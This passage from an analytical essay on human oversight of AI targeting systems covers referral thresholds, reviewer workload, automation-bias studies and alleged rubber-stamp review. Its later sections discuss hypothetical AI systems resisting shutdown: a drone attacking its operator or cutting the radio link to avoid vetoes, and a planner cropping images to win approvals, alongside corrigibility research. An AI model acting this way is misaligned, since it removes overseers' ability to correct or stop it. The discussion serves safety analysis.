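The estimate should also account for how uncertain it is. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose a risk matrix that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. An unlikely event can receive a higher rating when the knowledge behind the estimate is weak. The principle is sensible, but their illustrative matrix is far too coarse for individual strikes. Its lowest band covers every likelihood up to 20 percent and rates even major harm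 there as "low", while the basic rule can call for a review at 0.2 percent. An operator can apply the same principle by using the highest plausible value of p instead of the best guess.

### Sending different triggers to different ranks

If every trigger goes to the same officer, that officer must divide their attention between doubts about a blurred image and life-and-death decisions. A tiered system sends doubts about the evidence to operators and analysts, and forecasts above the operator's limit to the engagement authority.

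For triggers that measure doubt, the basic rule can also show when a second review is worthwhile. Suppose an operator's review costs 1 and stops half of the wrongful strikes, while a commander's review costs 10 and stops half of those that remain. If p, the probability that a strike is wrongful, starts at 4 percent, it falls to about 2 percent once the operator has approved the strike. With a loss of 1,000 per wrongful strike, the commander's review then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or about 10, which just covers its cost. If p starts at 2 percent, the commander's review prevents an expected loss of about 5, half its cost.

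The result depends on the commander catching errors that the operator missed. A commander who sees the same image and reads the operator's reasons first may repeat the mistake, so a second tier should receive some evidence that the first didn't use.

Questions of authority should go straight to the person who can answer them, because intermediate ranks add delay and can't approve the strike. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programmers, advises naming the person or role that owns each decision, since without an owner no one is accountable for the verdict. In a headquarters that works around the clock, this means naming a deputy for every shift.

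### Five hundred proposals and 60 reviews

The same guide argues that a referral percentage means little without the expected number of cases for people to review. Suppose a headquarters receives 500 proposals a day, 20 of them wrongful, and its reviewers can examine 60 properly. The five triggers refer about 107 proposals, made up of 18 of the 20 wrongful ones and about 89 of the 480 sound ones.

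The headquarters can rush all 107 reviews, loosen the triggers until they refer only 60 cases, or accept fewer proposals. Assume that careful reviewers stop half of the wrongful strikes they see, that rushed reviewers stop a quarter, and that the looser triggers refer only 13 of the 20 wrongful strikes.

| Response | Proposals | Reviews | Wrongful strikes stopped | Wrongful strikes that go ahead |
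|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush the reviews | 500 | 107 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| Loosen the triggers | 500 | 60 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Accept fewer proposals | 280 | 60 | 5 | 6 |

Accepting fewer proposals prevents about seven more wrongful strikes a day than loosening the triggers, but it also gives up about 211 sound strikes. With L = 1,000, the reduction is worthwhile if those strikes are worth less than about 35 each. An average lawful strike was worth 50 in the earlier example, so cutting proposals at random would be a mistake. But a headquarters can drop or postpone the least valuable proposals first, and if those are worth 10 each, the reduction is clearly right. If even the least valuable strikes are worth more than 35, the command needs more reviewers.

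Loosening the threshold should come last because it lowers the value placed on civilian lives without anyone deciding to. If a busy staff raises the threshold from 0.2 percent to 2 percent to clear the queue, and r and c are unchanged, the effect is the same as reducing L from 1,000 to 100. But a longer queue doesn't make a wrongful strike any less terrible.

Research on referral under limited capacity mostly lets the threshold move. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can send questions to a queue of human experts. The best policy refers a question when the expected loss from an error exceeds the combined burden of the review and the delay it causes for later questions. As the queue grows, the system tends to accept more doubtful answers, and when the queue is full, it accepts all of them. This may be tolerable for a chatbot,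 but a targeting system that followed the same policy would release strikes that needed review. When its queue is full, a targeting system should stop proposing new strikes instead.

The algorithm in the same study starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and refers more cases to experts until their reviews justify trusting the model. Only expert review shows whether an answer was right, so if the estimate is too high early on, too few cases may be reviewed to ever reveal the error. A headquarters could do the same in a new area, and could keep a few of its 60 daily reviews for randomly chosen proposals that triggered no indicators.

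Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, however many cases they receive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead models a reviewer of AI agents' actions who misses dangerous actions more often as referrals increase. The model shows how the threshold and the workload interact, but because the reviewer is simulated, a commander can't use it to find the point at which real performance starts to fall.

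### Designs that encode legal tests

Some researchers have tried to build the law into the software. The best-known early design is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed in the late 2000s with US Army funding. The governor is a checkpoint between the software that plans an attack and the weapon. It blocks the attack if any prohibition drawn from the laws of war applies, or if no obligation drawn from the mission's orders calls for it. It also looks for a weapon and firing position that would achieve the aim with acceptable civilian harm, and blocks the attack if there are none.

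This design avoids the weakness of a weighted sum, because no target is valuable enough to outweigh a prohibition. But the governor applies its rules only to the facts it receives. If the records list a school as a naval building, a rule against attacking schools won't block the strike. Arkin's governor therefore needs the indicators of doubt as much as a human commander does.

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose a more detailed structure in which machine learning predicts the results of each possible attack and scores the military advantage and the civilian harm. Explicit rules then apply the legal tests. One test divides harm by advantage and rejects the attack if the result is above a set limit. The system discards any attack that fails a test and ranks the rest by military advantage. Because the rules are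 separate from the predictions, an investigator can see which tests an attack passed or failed.

The difficulty is scoring advantage and harm. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that commanders don't put numbers on either, and suggest training the software on ratings by human annotators. The scores would then depend on who the annotators were and what they had been told. One of the formulas is also questionable, because it is meant to minimise harm but selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. If one attack has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, and another has a harm of 6 and an advantage of 40, the formula selects the second, which does three times the harm, even if the first would have been enough.

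*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI agent, including any autonomous weapon, under an identified legal person and checking its legal instructions every time it acts. This could help establish whose authority a weapon was using, but it wouldn't settle whether the expected harm is excessive.

All these designs are safer for stopping attacks than for approving them. A commander can reconsider a strike that the software wrongly rejects, but the people in the target area have no such remedy if it wrongly certifies a strike as proportionate. A program can therefore reject an attack that clearly fails a test, but a person should still judge any attack that passes and is forecast to harm civilians.

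### Can anyone put a price on L?

The basic rule requires a value for L, and many people will object that no number can represent the killing of a family. In business, engineers can estimate the loss from an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, sets the cost of an undetected mistake at the revenue a company loses when customers leave. There is no comparable measure in war. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers to the principles of the law of war, partly because the numbers could seem arbitrary. Nayak and colleagues set a minimum ratio of military advantage to harm, 15, but call it illustrative and note that no court has adopted it.

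Every threshold implies a value for a wrongful strike, whether or not anyone states it. Rearranging the basic rule gives L = c ÷ (p × r), with p set at the threshold. Suppose a command refuses to put a value on a wrongful strike but refers only cases with at least a 1 percent chance of being wrongful. If reviewers stop half the errors and the only burden of a review is three minutes of staff time, the command is treating a wrongful strike as equal to 200 reviews, or ten hours of work. Few commanders would defend that figure in public. Those who want to keep the threshold would have to show that delay does other harm, such as endangering troops, and say how much.

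This doesn't fully answer the objection. A number assigned to the loss can become an excuse, as a casualty limit can, and a strike isn't lawful just because its expected loss is smaller than the burden of a review. It also matters who sets the number, since the people who would bear the loss have no say in it. The number is best used to identify thresholds nobody could justify.

Many cases don't require a precise value of L. If a strike has a 5 percent chance of being wrongful and reviewers stop half the errors, a review is worthwhile whenever L is above 40. Someone who sets L at 1,000 and someone who sets it at a million would both refer that strike. They would disagree about a strike with a 0.1 percent chance of being wrongful, which needs a review only if L is above 2,000. In such cases, a named commander should choose the value before the operation and record the reasons.

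## Holding fire and giving the reviewer a real decision

When a system refers a strike to a human and nobody answers, its default setting determines whether it fires. The system can either hold fire until a person approves or proceed unless a person objects.

The choice of default matters most when a headquarters is overloaded. If the default is to hold, slow reviews mean fewer strikes, and commanders have a reason to find more reviewers. If the default is to proceed, strikes continue at the same rate with less scrutiny, and commanders may not notice that anything is wrong.

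### When holding is the better default

The basic rule for referrals extends to this choice. As before, p is the chance that a strike is wrongful and L is the loss if it goes ahead. H is the loss from holding fire on a lawful target. If nobody answers, holding is better when:

p × L > (1 − p) × H

With L = 1,000 and invented values for H, the results are very different in three situations.

| Situation | Loss from holding (H) | Hold if p is above |
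|---|---|---|
| Supply depot that will still be there tomorrow | 2 | 0.2% |
| Truck about to drive away | 50 | 4.8% |
| Missile about to hit a crowded base | 10,000 | 91% |

Holding fire on the depot only causes a delay. Any doubt that would justify a referral in the earlier example, where the threshold was also 0.2 percent, therefore justifies holding fire too.

The truck is a harder case. If p is 1 percent, the formula favours attacking without an answer. But p is only an estimate, and the system referred the case because something about it was in doubt. Holding fire may also lose less than it seems to, since a truck that drives away can often be found again. If the rules of engagement reserve the decision for a particular commander, an unanswered message gives nobody the authority to strike, so the formula doesn't apply.

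Proceeding is usually right for the missile, but it still depends on the evidence. In the earlier example based on the Patriot cases, an object that did not reply was friendly about 98 percent of the time. That is above the 91 percent limit, so a missing reply alone would not justify firing.

### Counting the seconds

A reviewer has until the last moment the weapon can be stopped, which may be well before impact. Software, radio links and reading take up part of that time. The table gives invented time budgets, in seconds, for a planned strike on a depot, a defence against a missile, and a drone that has been out of contact with its operator for ten minutes.

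| | Depot | Missile | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until an answer comes too late | 21,600 | 35 | 900 |
| Classify the target and prepare the referral | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait for a free reviewer or a radio link | 3,600 | 0 | 600 |
| Notice and read the referral | 600 | 10 | 60 |
| Send the answer and act on it | 60 | 2 | 5 |
| Left for judgment | 17,040 | 8 | 220 |

The depot's reviewer has more than four and a half hours, enough to order a new photograph and consult a lawyer. Holding fire until someone approves is the right default.

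In the eight seconds the missile leaves, an officer who already knows that a friendly aircraft is due could press a stop button, but could not ask a neighbouring unit what its screen shows. If the missile were faster and left 20 seconds instead of 35, the budget would be seven seconds short even without any time for the officer to think. CNA (2018) cites supersonic sea-skimming missiles as an example of a threat that allows very little time to react. A defence against them has to proceed by default.

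The time the reviewer has to decide depends on when the drone's radio link returns. If it never does, the reviewer has no time, and the drone should normally hold its fire and fly home. Commanders may object that an enemy could then prevent every strike by jamming the radio. They can partly solve this problem by approving a narrow attack in advance, such as one on a radar on an uninhabited ridge.

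The truck on the road is poorly suited to such an approval, because any observation of that road is out of date within a couple of minutes. Each approval should therefore have an expiry time, and a drone still out of contact at that time should not attack.

### Moving the review earlier

A commander who switches on an automatic defence is in effect approving every shot it will take. According to CNA, in one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 an operator ordered the batteries into operating mode without examining the track on the screen, and the system fired a few seconds later. The order to change modes was the last human decision, so someone needed to ask what the object was before giving it.

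Limiting how long a system runs in automatic mode reduces the number of chances for a mistake. Suppose two friendly aircraft an hour fly past a battery, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of drawing fire. Over eight hours in automatic mode, the risk of firing on at least one friendly aircraft is about 1.6 percent. If the commander switches the system to automatic only for the half hour when intelligence expects an attack, the risk falls to 0.1 percent. Limiting the area can reduce the risk further by excluding the corridor that returning aircraft use.

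Limits on target type work best where there are few civilians and the targets are distinctive. CNA lists missiles, tactical aircraft and armoured vehicles among the easier targets. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) reaches a similar view from his experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

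Hepworth and colleagues prefer this kind of command, in which people set the intent and the limits, to direct control of each action. It suits missile defence much better than operations in a village, because limits set in advance depend on how well people can predict what the weapon will encounter.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Holding fire until someone approves protects nobody if that person approves everything. Dorsey notes that people often treat errors in decision-support systems as minor because they assume human oversight will correct them. Several experiments have tested this assumption.

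In the largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, with parts of the image hidden.

After most of these first answers, participants received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

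Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people more trusting of its advice, though they seem to be more careful when they know a lot. People switched more often when the images were harder, and less often if they had done well during practice.

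These results are limited evidence about strike reviewers. Switching includes the correction of real mistakes, so it isn't a direct measure of automation bias. The factors in the statistical models explained only about 2 percent of the variation in switching, so a commander could not predict much about a reviewer from their background. The participants were also members of the public doing a single task with nothing at stake.

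Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

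The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the comparable civilians hardly distinguished between a tested adviser and an untested one. This is encouraging because it suggests that officers can learn to adjust their trust to evidence of reliability. But the cadets also did much better in practice, with 77 percent correct against the civilians' 52, and took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The model adjusts for practice scores, but the study can't show that military training caused the difference.

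Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so it is weak evidence that either group distrusted the AI.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report a harsher result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember which symbol it had carried, hear a robot's opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could be wrong, and its advice was random.

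When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed 58 percent of their identifications, and the 423 in the second reversed 67 percent. In those cases accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its opinion contained no information.

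One likely reason for the gap between the cadets and Holbrook's participants is that the cadets could check by looking at the aircraft, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory and the robot. A reviewer who receives only a label and a score is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants. Providing the images lets the reviewer test the advice. The groups and tasks also differed in other ways, and neither experiment involved experienced targeting officers using a real system.

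### The Vincennes

People can also reject a machine's correct output. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on its own wrong judgment. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

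If either the software or a crew member has evidence that a target is civilian, the other should have to explain that evidence before anyone fires, as long as there is time. This is better than a rule that people should distrust the machine, which would not have helped the passengers. The display can help by plotting the aircraft's height over the last minute, because a rising line is harder to misread under stress than a number that changes every second.

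### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegations of nominal review concern Israel's Lavender system. Longreads (2024) quotes +972 Magazine's account, in which an intelligence officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officer described normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Ynetnews reports that the army approved Lavender for extensive use after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and put its accuracy at 90 percent.

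If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list at its peak were there by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman marked in error but almost none of the wrongly marked men. In the earlier example, even a command with careful reviewers should drop the strike when the chance of error reaches 8.9 percent, and the error rate here is 10 percent.

Longer reviews would have been possible, though they would have taken a lot of work. At ten minutes per name, 50 officers could have reviewed 37,000 names in about 15 eight-hour days.

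The army denies using AI to designate people as targets (Washington Times, 2024). Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, the fault was in the threshold rather than the reviewer, but it was still a fault, because a commander who accepts a high error rate needs a more thorough review to compensate.

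As RUSI cautioned, outsiders can't check either account, but the army's logs could settle much of the dispute by showing how long officers kept each file open and how many targets they refused.

More time would help reviewers only if they also had better evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and rough approximations. An officer who spends ten minutes rereading the same faulty data may still approve the same mistake.

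### What a referral should show

A useful referral gives the reviewer a specific question and the means to answer it. For the truck with two warm figures beside it, the screen might show the following.

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two people beside the truck; the approved forecast assumed none |
| Raw imagery | Live video without labels, next to the image the commander approved |
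| Contrary evidence | No visible weapons; one analyst thinks the figures are villagers |
| Age of the data | Video: live. Identification of the truck: 12 minutes. Report on the area: 9 days |
| Possible answers | Approve, refuse or ask for more information |

The trigger should come first so the reviewer knows what has changed. Without it, the reviewer may spend the available time rechecking that the vehicle is a truck.

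Contrary evidence needs its own place on the screen because people tend not to pass it on to whoever makes the decision. In February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for about three and a half hours and took them for an enemy force. Imagery analysts told the crew that children were present, but according to CNA, the troops on the ground who had to decide on the attack never learned this. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. A referral should include such a report in the analyst's own words, without a summary by the crew that wants to strike.

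Agreement among sources can also mislead. In August 2009, Ramos authorised his platoon to fire in the mountains of Afghanistan after radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all agreed. The platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, although he opposes letting it make the decision. In such a case, a referral could also show which reports might have influenced one another, because soldiers who have all heard that the enemy is closing in are not independent witnesses.

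Refusing should take no more effort than approving. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation, a tired reviewer with 20 cases waiting has a reason to approve. It would be safer to require a short reason for every approval that could harm civilians, and none for a refusal until the urgent work is over.

The reviewer also needs to know how often the software is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2 percent of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. RisCanvi's screen doesn't show officials that track record. A targeting system should display its error rate for the current conditions, such as haze or an unfamiliar town, and state when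 nobody has measured it.

### How many cases one person can review

Oliverio reported that critics at a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate. How serious this problem is depends partly on the number of reviewers. The first day of the Iran campaign averaged one target every 86 seconds. At that pace, giving each target a ten-minute review would require seven people working at once, or 21 over three shifts, which is a small number for a large armed force.

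Adding people doesn't help when only one commander has the authority to approve. At the same pace, ten-minute reviews would give that commander seven times as much work as one person can do. The command then has to delegate some authority, prepare more of the targets beforehand or slow down.

No published experiment appears to establish how many strikes one person can review well in a shift, so each command has to measure this for itself. A minimum reading time is easy to enforce, but it doesn't ensure careful review, because a reviewer can stare at the screen for a minute and then approve. Logs are more informative. If they show that nearly all approvals come within 20 seconds, however difficult the case, the reviewers probably aren't examining the evidence.

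Planted test cases measure performance more directly. The headquarters takes old cases in which investigators have established that the target was civilian, adds them to the queue, and counts how many the reviewers refuse. The fraction refused is an estimate of r, the share of wrongful strikes that reviewers stop, which the basic rule for referrals requires. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

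A few tests aren't enough to judge one reviewer. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted cases, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 40 to 60 percent. A headquarters that reviews 60 cases a day and plants six of them would need about 17 days to collect 100 results, so it should pool results across the team.

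Test cases also keep reviewers alert by making it normal to find something wrong. But they use up review time. They must also have no connection to any weapon, so that mistakenly approving one can't cause a real attack. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. They also need to see the results, because the purpose is to find out whether the arrangement works. If most of the team misses the same case, the workload or the screen is probably at fault.

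### A second reviewer who has not seen the advice

Advice may do more damage when people see it before they form a view. Agudo and colleagues tested this with a simulated court task. In the first of two experiments, 150 people read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. Half saw an AI's assessment first, and half gave their own judgment first. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Across the experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging.

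The participants were laypeople, though Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research in which professionals behaved no differently. The West Point results suggest this may not hold for officers, but the remedy is simple enough to try. Holbrook and colleagues likewise suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request.

For a strike, a second reviewer could examine the imagery without seeing the software's label, its score or the first reviewer's answer. The question put to the reviewer also has to be neutral. "What is in this picture?" is better than "Is this a military truck?", which reveals the software's label.

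Suppose the first reviewer misses half of the wrongful strikes. If the second reviewer works independently and misses half of those, 25 percent get past both. If the second reviewer sees the software's advice and the first approval, and so misses nine in ten of the errors the first reviewer missed, 45 percent get past both. The second review then adds very little protection, though it takes just as long.

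Two independent reviewers will sometimes disagree about a sound target, which adds delay. A headquarters that can't accept that delay for every referral could assign two reviewers only to strikes that might kill civilians and to a random sample of the rest. If the reviewers disagree, the system should hold fire and send both answers to the commander.

### Is the trigger pull the right place for human control?

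The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) argues that human control at the final trigger pull protects civilians poorly. Human misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province saw figures digging and moving rocks on a ridge. The soldiers had come under attack every day for a week, and one of the figures seemed to have a weapon. The commander approved an attack, but the figures were people cutting grass with sickles. The attack killed a girl and wounded four others.

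A better view of the target doesn't necessarily prevent civilian casualties. CNA cites a study of operations in Afghanistan that found drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and precise weapons. It attributes this to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and notes that the finding is specific to that time and place.

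CNA would put more human judgment into the earlier steps. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity in an area before an operation, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery or bombs. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of effectiveness and no increase in friendly casualties. Several policies changed together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

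This is a strong argument against relying on the last check alone. But the evidence comes from incidents in which the check failed, so it doesn't show that the check is useless. When a soldier recognises a farmer and lowers the rifle, there is usually no casualty to investigate or count.

In CNA's account of the Uruzgan strike, a late check partly worked. After the first missiles hit, the helicopter pilots saw people running from the vehicles in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear. They stopped the attack and reported that they might have hit civilians. An earlier review should have prevented the strike, but once it had begun, only someone watching could have stopped it.

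The last check should therefore be narrower than the earlier review. Hours before a strike, a reviewer can assess whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive. In the final seconds, the operator should check whether anything has changed since approval. With the approved image and the live one side by side, an operator could spot two new figures beside the truck in ten seconds. Identifying them would take longer, so the operator should hold fire and refer the case.

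## Keeping operators from becoming an acceptable cost

An operator who holds fire because of two unidentified figures may stay in danger for several more minutes, and may be blamed if the final decision is wrong. The people who run an automated system can be harmed in three ways. The system's objective may trade their safety against the mission, commanders may leave them exposed because the machine is fast, or they may be held responsible for an error that other people built into the system.

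### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that turned on its operator. The drone's task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator gave the final yes or no. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, so every "no" meant fewer points, and it killed the operator. Hamilton said its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

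No such simulation took place. According to an update to The War Zone's 2023 story, Hamilton later told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he "mis-spoke". He had described a hypothetical case from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running one. The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, but Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and the logic of the scoring is easy to check.

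### Why a penalty fails

Suppose a drone earns 10 points per target and loses 50 for harming its operator. The operator would veto eight of the 20 targets.

| Course of action | Targets destroyed | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the vetoes | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Harm the operator | 20 | 50 | 150 |
| Cut the radio link | 20 | 0 | 200 |

The drone would lose 80 points to the vetoes but only 50 for harming the operator, so harming the operator still gives it a higher score. A penalty of 100 would prevent that, unless the operator wanted to veto 11 or more targets. Neither penalty applies to cutting the radio link, which is why the drone attacks the tower next in Hamilton's story.

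A more ordinary danger is that the program puts the operator at risk without trying to remove the veto. With a 50-point penalty for harming the operator, a strike with a 10 percent chance of doing so has an expected penalty of 5 points and earns 10. The program would accept any risk up to 20 percent for a single target. The penalty would have to be 10,000 points for the program to refuse risks above 0.1 percent, the level at which American danger-close rules require a commander's consent.

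Software that only labels images can't act on this arithmetic. To do so, a program must choose among actions, at least one of which affects the operator or the link, and must either predict the result of that action or discover it by trial and error in training.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that the step from operator to tower is to be expected. If a program treats its goal as settled and places no value on a veto's ability to correct mistakes, anything that makes the veto less likely to be used helps the program achieve its goal. A goal that values human welfare doesn't remove this incentive, because the program can weaken a veto without hurting the person who holds it. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't cover programs that are uncertain of their goals, and that the number of real systems that fit his description is disputed.

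Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more sceptical of such arguments. He mainly addresses claims about human extinction, but one of his objections applies here too. A system can have many goals, including respect for what people want, so it won't necessarily avoid shutdown just because doing so would serve one of them. This is a good objection to predictions about AI in general, but it is less reassuring about a drone whose designers award points only for targets.

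### Rules that points can't outweigh

The War Zone asked why the imagined drone would lose points for attacking friendly forces when its designers could have made such attacks impossible. An absolute constraint could do that, for example by preventing weapon release within a set distance of the operator's position, whatever the target is worth.

Such a constraint covers only what its designers thought of. A list that protects the operator and the tower may omit a relay aircraft or the generator that powers the tower. The constraint also relies on accurate positions, which can become outdated when crews move.

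Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a more general design. A corrigible system is one that accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that no single reward score can guarantee this in every setting where a system can be switched off or can tamper with its own reward. He therefore ranks five separate goals:

1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off switch working.
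3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible side effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. This works only because the task reward has an upper limit. In the penalty example, 20 targets can earn at most 200 points, so a 201-point deduction for acting without permission always outweighs them. The deduction is for not waiting, so it applies in full whenever the system acts without permission. If it were for harming the operator instead, the expected deduction would shrink with the probability of harm, and the system could again score higher by taking a small risk.

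Nayebi's guarantee weakens when the system learns these goals from data. The chance of failure then has an upper bound that depends on the size of the learning errors, but it isn't zero. He also shows that a system can defer perfectly and still do more harm than good, so deference doesn't replace any of the checks on the target.

### Taking the operator's answer out of the score

Another remedy is to make sure the program neither gains nor loses reward when someone stops it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes brought in.

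"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour and having the robot learn as if it will never be interrupted again. Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning values each action as though the best available action will follow, so a forced stop doesn't lower the value. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually followed, so stops do affect what it learns, but a simple change fixes this.

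The proof for these methods assumes that the robot can return from any situation to any other and can keep trying every action. That is reasonable in a simulator, but nobody can undo a strike. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have specified the task correctly, so the robot has nothing to learn from an interruption. But operators often refuse strikes for reasons the system should learn from, such as the target being a school bus. It would be safer to exclude such a refusal from the score during the mission and let investigators add the bus to the training examples later.

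It is hard to choose the right credit for accepting a stop. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a program that must cross a grid to reach a target, passing a square that may trigger a shutdown request. If the designers penalise the program for refusing the request, its best route includes a detour to a button that disables such requests. If they reward it for accepting, it loops back to trigger more requests.

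A drone could go wrong in the same two ways. If a hold earns nothing, the drone has an incentive to avoid holds. If a hold earns more than a strike, it gains by proposing targets the operator is sure to refuse. Giving holds and strikes equal credit removes both incentives, but a flat 10 points for every proposal would reward proposing a farm truck as a target as much as proposing a rocket launcher.

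Hudson's remedy is to reward the program for accepting a stop with what it predicts the action would have earned if it had refused, plus a small bonus. A proposal that looks valuable then earns the same credit whether or not the operator approves it. If the program has mistaken the farm truck for a launcher, it will still propose the strike, but it gains nothing by resisting the refusal. Hudson proves that this doesn't reduce performance under stated conditions, whereas Thorstad warns that technical remedies for shutdown resistance tend to reduce it. The evidence so far comes from small grid worlds and instructions to language models, not weapons. Hudson also points out that the scheme doesn't discourage ways of blocking a stop that carry no penalty, so cutting the link must always carry one.

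The simplest way to make a drone lose by cutting off its operator is to require the operator's approval for each strike. If the drone destroys the communications tower that relays approval, it can no longer fire or earn any reward. A system that lets the drone fire unless it receives a "no" would instead free it to fire once the tower was gone. The release mechanism should check for approval itself, and the software that plans the attack should have no control over that check.

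This shifts the program's incentive to getting approval. A program that earns points for approved strikes could learn to present evidence in whatever way wins the most approvals, such as cropping the two figures out of the picture. Clark describes the extreme case as a veto that formally exists but nobody ever uses. Designers should therefore not score the program on its approval rate, and should have a separate program choose the images the reviewer sees.

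### The off-switch game

All these remedies limit a machine from outside. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a machine would have its own reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

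Suppose a correct strike is worth 10, a wrong strike is worth −20, and switching off is worth 0. The table gives the expected value of acting and of asking.

| Robot's estimate that the strike is right | Act without asking | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Asking someone who never errs is always at least as good as acting without asking, because that person stops only the wrong strikes. The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that a strike is right, and disappears at 100 percent. If the person errs one time in five, a robot that is 90 percent sure does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't let a toddler on board switch it off.

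The result is awkward for targeting, because the percentages are the machine's own estimates. An overconfident classifier would refer fewer decisions to a human just when it was most likely to be wrong. Tired reviewers would also make referral look less worthwhile, as weak reviewers did under the referral rule. Too much uncertainty is a different problem, because, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out, a very unsure robot will ask so often that it is of little use.

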